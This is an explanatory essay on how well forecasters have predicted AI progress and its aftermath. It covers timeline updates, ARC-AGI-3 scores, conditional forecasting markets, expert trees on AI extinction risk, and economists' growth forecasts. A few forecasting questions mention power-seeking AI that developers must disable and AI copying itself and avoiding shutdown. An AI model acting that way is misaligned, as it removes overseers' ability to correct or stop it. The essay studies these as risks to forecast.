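The AI Futures Project is a small group that forecasts AI full time and publishes its reasoning. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues treated 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They have since moved their dates both earlier and later.

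By February 2026 the forecast dates were later, with Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier, and the three forecasters said that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

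Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds substantially in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down.

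Nobody can score that forecast yet. It depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate: METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters' simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median is February 2027, but it becomes later if the runs must also match the slower speed-up they estimate for May 2026. They have possible explanations for why the model was wrong, but no firm conclusion. The August forecast can be judged, and it was more confident but not more accurate.

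### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games with no instructions or stated goal, so players have to work out what counts as winning. The score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, put humans at 100% and the best AI at 0.26% in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026). On 3 September, it reported a top score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, though Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that this required a special setup. It scored about 30 points lower on the standard setup.

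The best record of early forecasts comes from two small markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In the first, *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, traders gave a 16% chance at the start of May. One trader put the chance below 1%, and another expected a score between 4% and 25% by the end of the year. Traders did better in the second, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* In mid-June, they gave a 15% chance of this happening before July, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. Their median date was around the end of 2026, and the official score passed 50% about four months before that. This was a respectable forecast, but a 52% chance by the end of the year was of little use for planning for the autumn.

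According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), the first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years and the second about one. By February 2026 a Google model had scored 84.6% on the second, as traders noted on Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The third version would have lasted until March 2027 if it had matched the second, or about ten weeks if lifetimes had shrunk fivefold again. Its actual lifetime was between these two estimates. Two earlier cases are thin evidence, but this crude method was more accurate than most of the opinions on Manifold.

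It is harder to say how much of the rise was a jump in ability, because scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled when GPT-5.6 could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of a long game. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, which OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra*, also came from the company's own harness. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that this is 37 points more than the same model scored on ARC Prize's harness. ARC Prize had also changed the scoring in April, after people had placed bets, but this added only about half a point.

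New benchmarks also generally exaggerate jumps. Their designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and there is no earlier trend to compare the rise with. A 62-point gain on the standard setup in just over five months is still remarkable, but AI Impacts' formula could not convert it into years of progress.

### Forecasts that came close

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the most accurate set of forecasts. Around the end of 2024, 421 survey respondents predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. In the last column of the table, 100% means that the median respondent expected exactly the gain that occurred.

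| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
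| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

These forecasts were far better than guesses, and equal accuracy would be a good result for forecasts of the aftermath. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was open. The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this to happen soon were no more accurate than the rest, so expecting rapid progress does not alone explain the good results.

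The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, set herself a harder test in January 2026. She named ten tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of doing each of the first five by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of the other five. If her probabilities were perfectly calibrated, AI would do about four of the first set and one of the second. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably done a third, making a simple story game. Of the harder tasks, she thought AI had achieved one in spirit, producing mathematical research worthy of a leading journal, but was nowhere near achieving another, organising a wedding. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but that her probabilities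 were holding up well.

Some forecasts of single events have also been right. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One such success is weak evidence of skill, since with enough public predictions somebody will be right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that have come due. One, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, was right. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

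### Whether a correction would help

If forecasters were always late by a similar amount, they could simply move their dates forward. Whether this would work depends on how the errors divide between a shared bias and scatter around it:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

On the four benchmarks in the second table that use percentages, the median forecast was too low by 6.6 points on average. That bias accounts for 43 of the mean squared error of 152. So even with hindsight, adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have removed just over a quarter of the squared error, cutting the typical miss from about 12 points to about 10. Four benchmarks are too few for a firm estimate, but the respondents were too high on one and nearly exact on another, so no single adjustment would have corrected every forecast.

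The bias is much larger in some groups than in others. On FrontierMath, the respondents above expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. The score reached 94% in September 2026. Company leaders have tended to predict progress too early, and Todd suggests that whatever they promise within six months will take six to 18 months. A correction for bias might therefore work if it were specific to the forecaster.

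The same forecaster can overestimate progress one year and underestimate it the next. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, but slowing down her 2026 forecasts to compensate would have made them worse. The AI Futures Project tried such a correction. In February 2026 it calculated that progress at 65% of its scenario's pace would put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, and it expected progress to be even slower than that. By November it judged AI's contribution to the pace of research to be five months ahead of the original scenario.

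Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests why. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. His forecasts became more accurate after he settled on the faster trend late that year. A correction like his can work while the new trend holds, but another jump would make it outdated, and he could not use his earlier errors to predict when that jump would come.

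## Conditional forecasting tournaments and markets

Even if nobody can say when the next jump will come, forecasters can commit themselves beforehand to a view of what would follow it. They do this by answering conditional questions, which usually work like this:

1. The organisers define the condition, with a deadline and a source that settles it. An example would be that an AI model doubles the previous record on a named hacking test before 1 January 2028.
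2. They define the outcome and start its clock at the jump, for instance a binding US rule within 180 days of the new record. Otherwise a rule from March could count as a consequence of a jump in June.
3. Forecasters give the probability of the outcome if the condition is met. In a conditional pair they also give a probability for the case where it is not met, which needs a substitute starting date, such as the deadline.
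4. Once it is clear whether the condition has been met, the organisers annul the forecast for the case that did not occur. Nobody gets a score for it, and a market returns the stakes.
5. They score the remaining forecast when the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score. They should count only forecasts from before the jump, or people who waited for the news will get credit for foresight.

Conditional forecasting takes many questions to produce a little evidence, because questions are annulled when their conditions aren't met. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, 100 questions yield about 10 scores, and the margin of error on a forecaster's average score is about three times as wide as it would be with 100 scores. This assumes that the conditions are unrelated. If all 100 questions depend on the same jump, there is a 90% chance of no scores and a 10% chance of 100 scores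 that all come from one event.

Each conditional pair yields one score, but nine out of ten of those scores would come from worlds without a jump. A good average score might therefore show only that the forecasters understand years without a jump.

### Markets that link events

SciCast, a prediction market on science and technology, let users bet on one event given another. IARPA funded it from June 2013 to June 2015. According to Overcoming Bias' *Announcing*, it replaced an earlier market on world events that used the same idea, which came from the economist Robin Hanson. Most users played for points, on questions such as whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone before the end of 2017.

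Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015), in *SciCast*, describe how it worked. Users traded with an automated market maker, so nobody had to wait for another person to take the other side of a bet. A user who moved the probability of an outcome from $p$ to $x$ would gain

$$b \ln\frac{x}{p}$$

points if that outcome occurred, where $b$ sets the size of the stakes. Suppose $b$ is 100 and a user raises the probability of a new rule, given a jump, from 40% to 60%. She gains 40.5 points if the jump comes and the rule follows, and loses 40.5 if the jump comes without the rule. If there is no jump, the market calls off the trade.

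If the true probability is 60%, her trade is worth 8.1 points on average when a jump comes. With a 10% chance of a jump, its expected value when she makes it is only 0.8 points. She has little reason to spend an evening researching the question, so prices for unlikely conditions may reflect less thought than other prices.

Her points are also tied up while she waits. Suppose she makes a second trade, lowering the probability of the rule if there is no jump from 40% to 20%, and could lose 69.3 points on it. A simple system would set aside 109.9 points to cover both trades. But a jump cannot both happen and not happen, so she can lose at most 69.3 points. SciCast's designers wrote software to calculate this maximum loss.

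The number of possible combinations of answers was a harder problem, since even 30 yes/no questions have more than a billion. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) reports a solution based on Bayesian networks, which store only the direct links between related events. With such a network, the market could update the probabilities of the other questions when one resolved.

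SciCast had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, but only about 200 forecasts a day, or about one per question every four days. Small payments for activity produced large bursts of trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. In November 2014 the organisers began a four-month contest that rewarded accuracy, with $2,250 for each of the top 15 participants and $225 for each of the next 135.

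IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that independent testers found SciCast "up to 40%" more accurate than existing benchmarks. That figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and the average may have been much lower. There seems to be no published accuracy figure for the conditional forecasts alone, so SciCast's record is evidence for the market as a whole but only weak evidence for the conditional forecasts, its most distinctive feature.

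Metaculus tried a simpler format in its *Conditional Cup* (2023), which ran from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024 and invited people to forecast a new conditional pair each week. Metaculus does not appear to have published an accuracy result for it either. Even one pair a week for the whole period would have produced only about 60 scores, and fewer from conditions that came true.

### Which conditions are worth asking about

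Because so few conditional forecasts can be scored, organisers need to choose their conditions well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) compares a good condition with a bad one. In its example, the chance of global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI scores above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and 10% if it does not. With the bad condition, a Red Sox win in the 2030 World Series, the chance is 15% either way.

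The Forecasting Research Institute turned this idea into a procedure. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. A conditional tree starts from an "ultimate question", in this case whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of this, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate. They picked two to five of these events to examine closely and estimated how much each would change their forecast of extinction if it happened.

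The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, precise enough to resolve without argument. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen. From these estimates the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much learning the answer would change a person's view on average, weighted by the probability of each answer. A question has a low value if it asks about an event that would greatly increase concern about extinction but almost certainly won't happen.

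McCaslin and colleagues express this value as a percentage of the uncertainty that a perfect answer to the ultimate question would remove. One standard way to calculate such a percentage uses entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a probability $p$:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If $U$ is the ultimate outcome and $C$ the earlier event, the share of uncertainty that the question removes is

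$$\frac{h(P(U)) - P(C)\,h(P(U \mid C)) - P(\text{not } C)\,h(P(U \mid \text{not } C))}{h(P(U))}$$

The Forecasting Research Institute gives a worked example from a related study, in which participants are asked whether an event will happen. A worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of the event at 20%. She would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. Learning the answer would reduce the entropy of her forecast from 0.811 to an average of 0.769, removing about 5% of her uncertainty. For a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, the reduction is about 9%. Measured with the Brier score instead of entropy, the sceptic's reduction is only 1.4%, so the choice of measure can change which questions look best.

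The researchers compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table shows the top five from each group and the average share of uncertainty about extinction that the superforecasters expected each question to remove.

| Question from the interviews | Share | Question from the platforms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
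| AI systems deprive many people of rights, money or services | 3.55% | A long-standing bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| A developer has to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could have been due to chance because there were so few questions and forecasters.

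The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, which try to attract forecasters and do not select questions for how informative they are about extinction. It also rests on eight people who spent at most a minute on each question. Value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the first questions resolve in 2030. Anyone can now answer four of the best questions, and the matching conditional pairs, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100.

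The top question is about an aftermath in which people die and institutions fail to respond. The superforecasters generally learned more from questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If the superforecasters are right, we would learn more about the largest risks by watching how societies handle smaller AI disasters than by watching test scores. But even their best question leaves about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved.

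### How much one answer could settle

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether good questions could reduce disagreement about AI risk. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Several participants who changed their minds attributed this to events outside the study.

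The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%. That figure averages over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could narrow the gap more. People discuss near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities far more often, but questions about them would do little to narrow the gap.

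The sceptics and the worried participants agreed much more about AI's capability than about its consequences. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work that depends on thinking, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among worried participants. This is some evidence against the claim that the aftermath is easier to forecast than the capability, although forecasters can agree and still be wrong, and the sceptics' date is more than four centuries away.

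### When a condition is only a symptom

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone deciding what to do. Karger and colleagues give the example of a steep carbon tax. Politicians might adopt one only after Florida was under water and warming was already out of control. Forecasters would then correctly expect a terrible climate in worlds with the tax, even if the tax helped.

This problem was at the centre of a debate in 2025 about decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and an organisation chooses the option with the best forecast. The blogger Dynomight argued that the prices in such a market combine the effect of a decision with whatever the decision reveals about the world. Suppose a company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and that replacing its chief executive would raise the chance of a profit by 10 points either way. The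 board, which knows the company's condition, usually acts only when there is trouble:

| | Healthy company | Company in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the board replaces the chief executive | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a profit if she stays | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a profit if she goes | 90% | 30% |

Traders who know these figures, but not which kind of company it is, should price the chance of a profit at 36% if she leaves and 74% if she stays. An organisation that followed these prices would keep her, even though replacing her would make a profit more likely in either kind of company.

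Defenders of decision markets replied that the distortion disappears if traders know as much as the people making the decision, or if prices determine the decision. Dynomight doubted the second remedy, because a trader may still take a high price as a sign that others know something. Choosing at random solves the problem, since a coin toss gives no information about the company. But if the board tossed a coin in 5% of cases and the market paid out only on those, the market would have to cancel 95% of trades.

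Nobody can randomly assign jumps in AI, and worlds with a jump next year differ from worlds without one in other ways too. They probably have more investment, more computing power and fiercer competition between countries. The forecaster who gave a new rule a 60% chance with a jump and 15% without one could have based her numbers on the following model, in which intense and mild rivalry between the United States and China are equally likely.

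| | Intense rivalry | Mild rivalry | Her overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jump | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Chance of a rule if there is a jump | 65% | 15% | 60% |
| Chance of a rule if there is no jump | 30% | 5% | 15% |

The overall figure with a jump is close to 65% because nine in ten jumps happen under intense rivalry. If something caused a jump regardless of the level of rivalry, the chance of a rule would be 40%, compared with 17.5% if something prevented one. So the jump itself adds 22.5 points, half of the 45-point gap between her conditional forecasts.

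Which figure to use depends on the decision. A company preparing for regulation after a jump can use the 60% figure, because it will face the rivalry as well as the jump. A government deciding whether to delay a powerful model needs the causal estimate. Knowing how intense the rivalry is would help it even more, because the effect is 35 points at one level of rivalry and 10 points at the other.

Forecasts about rival labs have the same problem. If chips become much cheaper, a jump is more likely, and competitors are more likely to match it quickly. The chance that they match it within 90 days could therefore be high in worlds with a jump, even if the jump did nothing to speed them up. The bias can also make a jump's effect look smaller than it is. Governments inclined to restrict AI may prevent jumps, so worlds with a jump may have governments less willing to act.

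Experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction was more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems deprived many people of rights, money or services. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, Will Aldred pointed out that such an event might both indicate that AI was dangerous and prompt action that reduced the danger. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each such question. It added that the worried participants in the study with the sceptics, many of whom were also experts in the conditional trees study, thought the risk would be lower after a series of escalating disasters, mostly because society would respond. Perhaps they expected deaths to provoke a stronger response than lost rights, but it is hard to be sure with so few people.

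Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the question of when politicians would adopt it, but nobody can ever resolve the forecast because the policy does not take effect that way. They propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled team. They concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

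### Running the same world twice

IARPA used simulations to study counterfactual forecasts, which are forecasts of what would have happened if circumstances had been different. In a simulation, researchers can change one thing, rerun it and see what difference the change made. Organisations rely on counterfactual forecasts whenever they draw lessons from a failure, but according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on their accuracy. Karger and colleagues say the FOCUS programme ran from 2018 to 2021 and cost tens of millions of dollars.

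According to IARPA, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports on one part of this work. Participants trained for an hour on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and for three hours on a method of analysis. In teams of three, they then spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about three what-if scenarios. They studied what had actually happened in the simulation, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed it and revised it.

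The best way to combine the answers used each person's early forecasts as well as their final ones, and reduced the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about factual outcomes increased the error by 0.0019. Both differences are tiny, and the second may be noise, but the second result doesn't support the assumption that people who are good at forecasting what will happen are also good at forecasting what difference a change would make. IARPA does not seem to have published an overall accuracy result for FOCUS, so it remains unclear how good people are at counterfactual forecasts.

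Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, have since built a similar test for AI models, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over hundreds of turns. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts later events, such as how many cities a civilisation will have. The test separates three quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | How the simulation settles it |
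|---|---|---|
| $P(Y)$ | Chance of outcome $Y$ | Continue the game |
| $P(Y \mid X)$ | Chance of $Y$ in games where $X$ happens by itself | Compare many games |
| $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X))$ | Chance of $Y$ if someone makes $X$ happen | Copy the saved game, impose $X$ and continue |

So far the researchers have tried two interventions, changing a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Their measure of how well forecasts allowed for the change was positive on average for all nine models, ranging from 0.013 to 0.062. As a check, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with conditional wording but no real change, and its Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government, it rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the wording alone does not explain the models' responses. But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would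 get by answering 50% every time, so the model responded to the change of government without forecasting its effects well.

The models' confidence was also a poor guide. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, the model forecast a level that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of ending up below. By 180 to 210 turns ahead, the treasury ended up below that level about half the time.

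Simulations could also supply hundreds of examples of rare shocks without waiting for real ones. Lee and colleagues warn, however, that the computer players in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and that skill in this game may not carry over to human opponents who adapt. Much of the aftermath of an AI jump consists of governments and AI companies adapting to one another.

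## What experts expect if AI advances rapidly

Tournaments and markets have produced few conditional forecasts that anyone can score, but researchers can also ask specialists what they would expect if AI advanced quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this for the US economy, surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Only a small share of the 4,866 experts invited took part, including two of the 50 famous economists the researchers had hoped to recruit. Weighting the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited made little difference to most results.

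Each respondent divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a skilled person a day | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
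| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance engineers | Cuts years of work to months or days | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if the AI system is as cheap and reliable as a person. AI could gradually reach the abilities described in even the rapid scenario, so that scenario is not quite a sudden capability jump.

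### Growth, work and wealth

The table gives economists' median forecasts. Those in the "overall" columns account for all three scenarios, and those in the "rapid" columns are conditional on the rapid scenario.

| Measure | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
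| Adults who have a job or are looking for one | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

It may seem odd that economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress but expect growth to stay about where it is. Their numbers are consistent, though. They expect growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, and weighting the three forecasts by their probabilities gives

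$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5$$

Economists expect ordinary growth because they think even the rapid scenario would add only about a percentage point to it. They most often cited slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

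The growth forecasts for 2030 understate what economists expect from advanced AI, because they average growth over 2025 to 2029, while the AI in each scenario may not arrive until the end of 2030. The forecasts for 2050 are a better guide. An extra percentage point of annual growth also compounds, and Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast.

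These changes would be large, but each has a precedent. Growth was about 4% a year in the two decades after the Second World War, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the nation's wealth in 1939. AI experts expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, 5.3% a year by 2050, but no group expected anything close to the 30% some writers on AI have discussed. Published forecasts vary far more than these medians. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports estimates from 0.1% to 30% for what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade.

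The economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their typical 80% interval ran from 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 and from 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey. The low end of the labour force range would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, while the high end would hardly differ from today.

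Economists who expected a boom also tended to expect mass job losses. Those who forecast growth of at least 5% by 2030 in the rapid scenario put labour force participation in 2050 at 46.6%, compared with 58% for the rest. The first group had only 15 members, so its exact figure means little, but AI experts, superforecasters and the public showed the same pattern.

Karger and colleagues attribute about ten million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. The economists forecast 55% labor force participation in 2050 in that scenario, compared with 59.2% in the slow one. In an adult population of 270 million, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers rounded down. They acknowledge that this is not a clean causal estimate, because worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too.

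### What the economists disagree about

In 2025, Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI and economic growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters mostly agree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy but disagree about how soon it will exist.

Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in the forecasts, which is the square of their standard deviation. For growth to 2030 they proceeded as follows:

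1. Each economist gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three.
2. From the economist's probability of the rapid scenario, they worked out what she must expect if it does not arrive. This treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one.
3. They pooled everyone's curves into a single distribution of possible growth rates, with a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points.
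4. They divided the variance of this distribution into four parts, according to whether it came from one person's uncertainty or from disagreement between people, and whether it concerned growth within a scenario or the choice of scenario.

They also worked through an example with two imaginary forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it arrives and 2% if it does not. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. The table compares these two forecasters with the real economists.

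| Source of variance | Imaginary pair | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will arrive | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will arrive | 11% | 0.3% |

The imaginary pair fit Cunningham's description because they disagree mainly about whether rapid progress will happen. Among the economists, about 98% of the disagreement is about what growth would be in a given scenario. But most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. That uncertainty grows when they assume rapid progress, raising the standard deviation from 1.49 to 1.98 points.

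In economists' forecasts for 2030, disagreement about outcomes within a given scenario accounted for a smaller share of the variance for jobs than for growth. In their 2050 forecasts, it accounted for a larger share of the variance for labour force participation (39.7%) than for growth (19.4%). Among AI experts, it accounted for 61.7% of the variance in 2050 participation forecasts. Disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for less than 1% in both groups.

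A simpler comparison supports the result. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average chance expected growth of 3.3% by 2030 if it happened, while those who gave it a lower chance expected 3.5%. An economist's estimate of how likely rapid progress is therefore predicts almost nothing about the effects she expects from it in the first few years.

The 0.3% needs some care, however, because it depends heavily on how much difference people think the scenarios would make:

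$$\text{variance from disagreement about the scenario} = (\text{gap in expected growth})^2 \times \text{variance of the probabilities}$$

The published shares imply that the economists' expected growth differs by only about one point between the rapid scenario and the rest. If the gap were ten points and the probabilities varied just as much, the variance from disagreement about those probabilities would be 100 times as large, or nearly twice the current variance from disagreement about growth within scenarios. So Cunningham could still be right about people who expect advanced AI to transform the economy, even though he seems to be wrong about these economists.

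Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI progress. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%, and the method counts the resulting differences in their forecasts as disagreement about growth. Correcting this would probably change little, because the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation suggests it would move one or two percentage points of the variance from disagreement about growth to disagreement about AI progress.

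Karger and colleagues also caution that two people who assume rapid progress may have different AI systems in mind. Each scenario combines skills that may not advance together, and one person may imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid while the other imagines something far beyond it. Either difference would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. Based on respondents' written explanations, the researchers think this had only a limited effect, because people who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical data displayed prominently in the survey, and that the sample lacked people with the most extreme views about AI.

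These percentages measure disagreement, not error. When economists disagree about growth in the rapid scenario, most of them must be wrong to some degree, but their median forecast could still be exactly right. Groups that agree can also be wrong. The five groups' overall forecasts for growth to 2030 lay between 2.4% and 2.5%, and all five will be far off if growth turns out to be 5%. The decomposition is evidence that economists find the consequences of AI hard to agree on, but not that they forecast those consequences less accurately than the pace of progress. The economists also estimate an 86% chance that the rapid scenario will not happen, in which case nobody could score their forecasts for it.

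In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but expected about the same growth if it happened (3.0%, compared with 3.3%). These results are consistent with people changing when they expect AI to advance without changing what they expect to follow. But the two panels contained different economists, so it is unclear whether anyone changed their mind.

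### The risk of an epidemic

A study of biological risk shows more clearly how a forecast of consequences can depend on a capability that the forecasters expected at the wrong time. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for 2028. The experts then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which a language model had shown a particular ability by early 2026.

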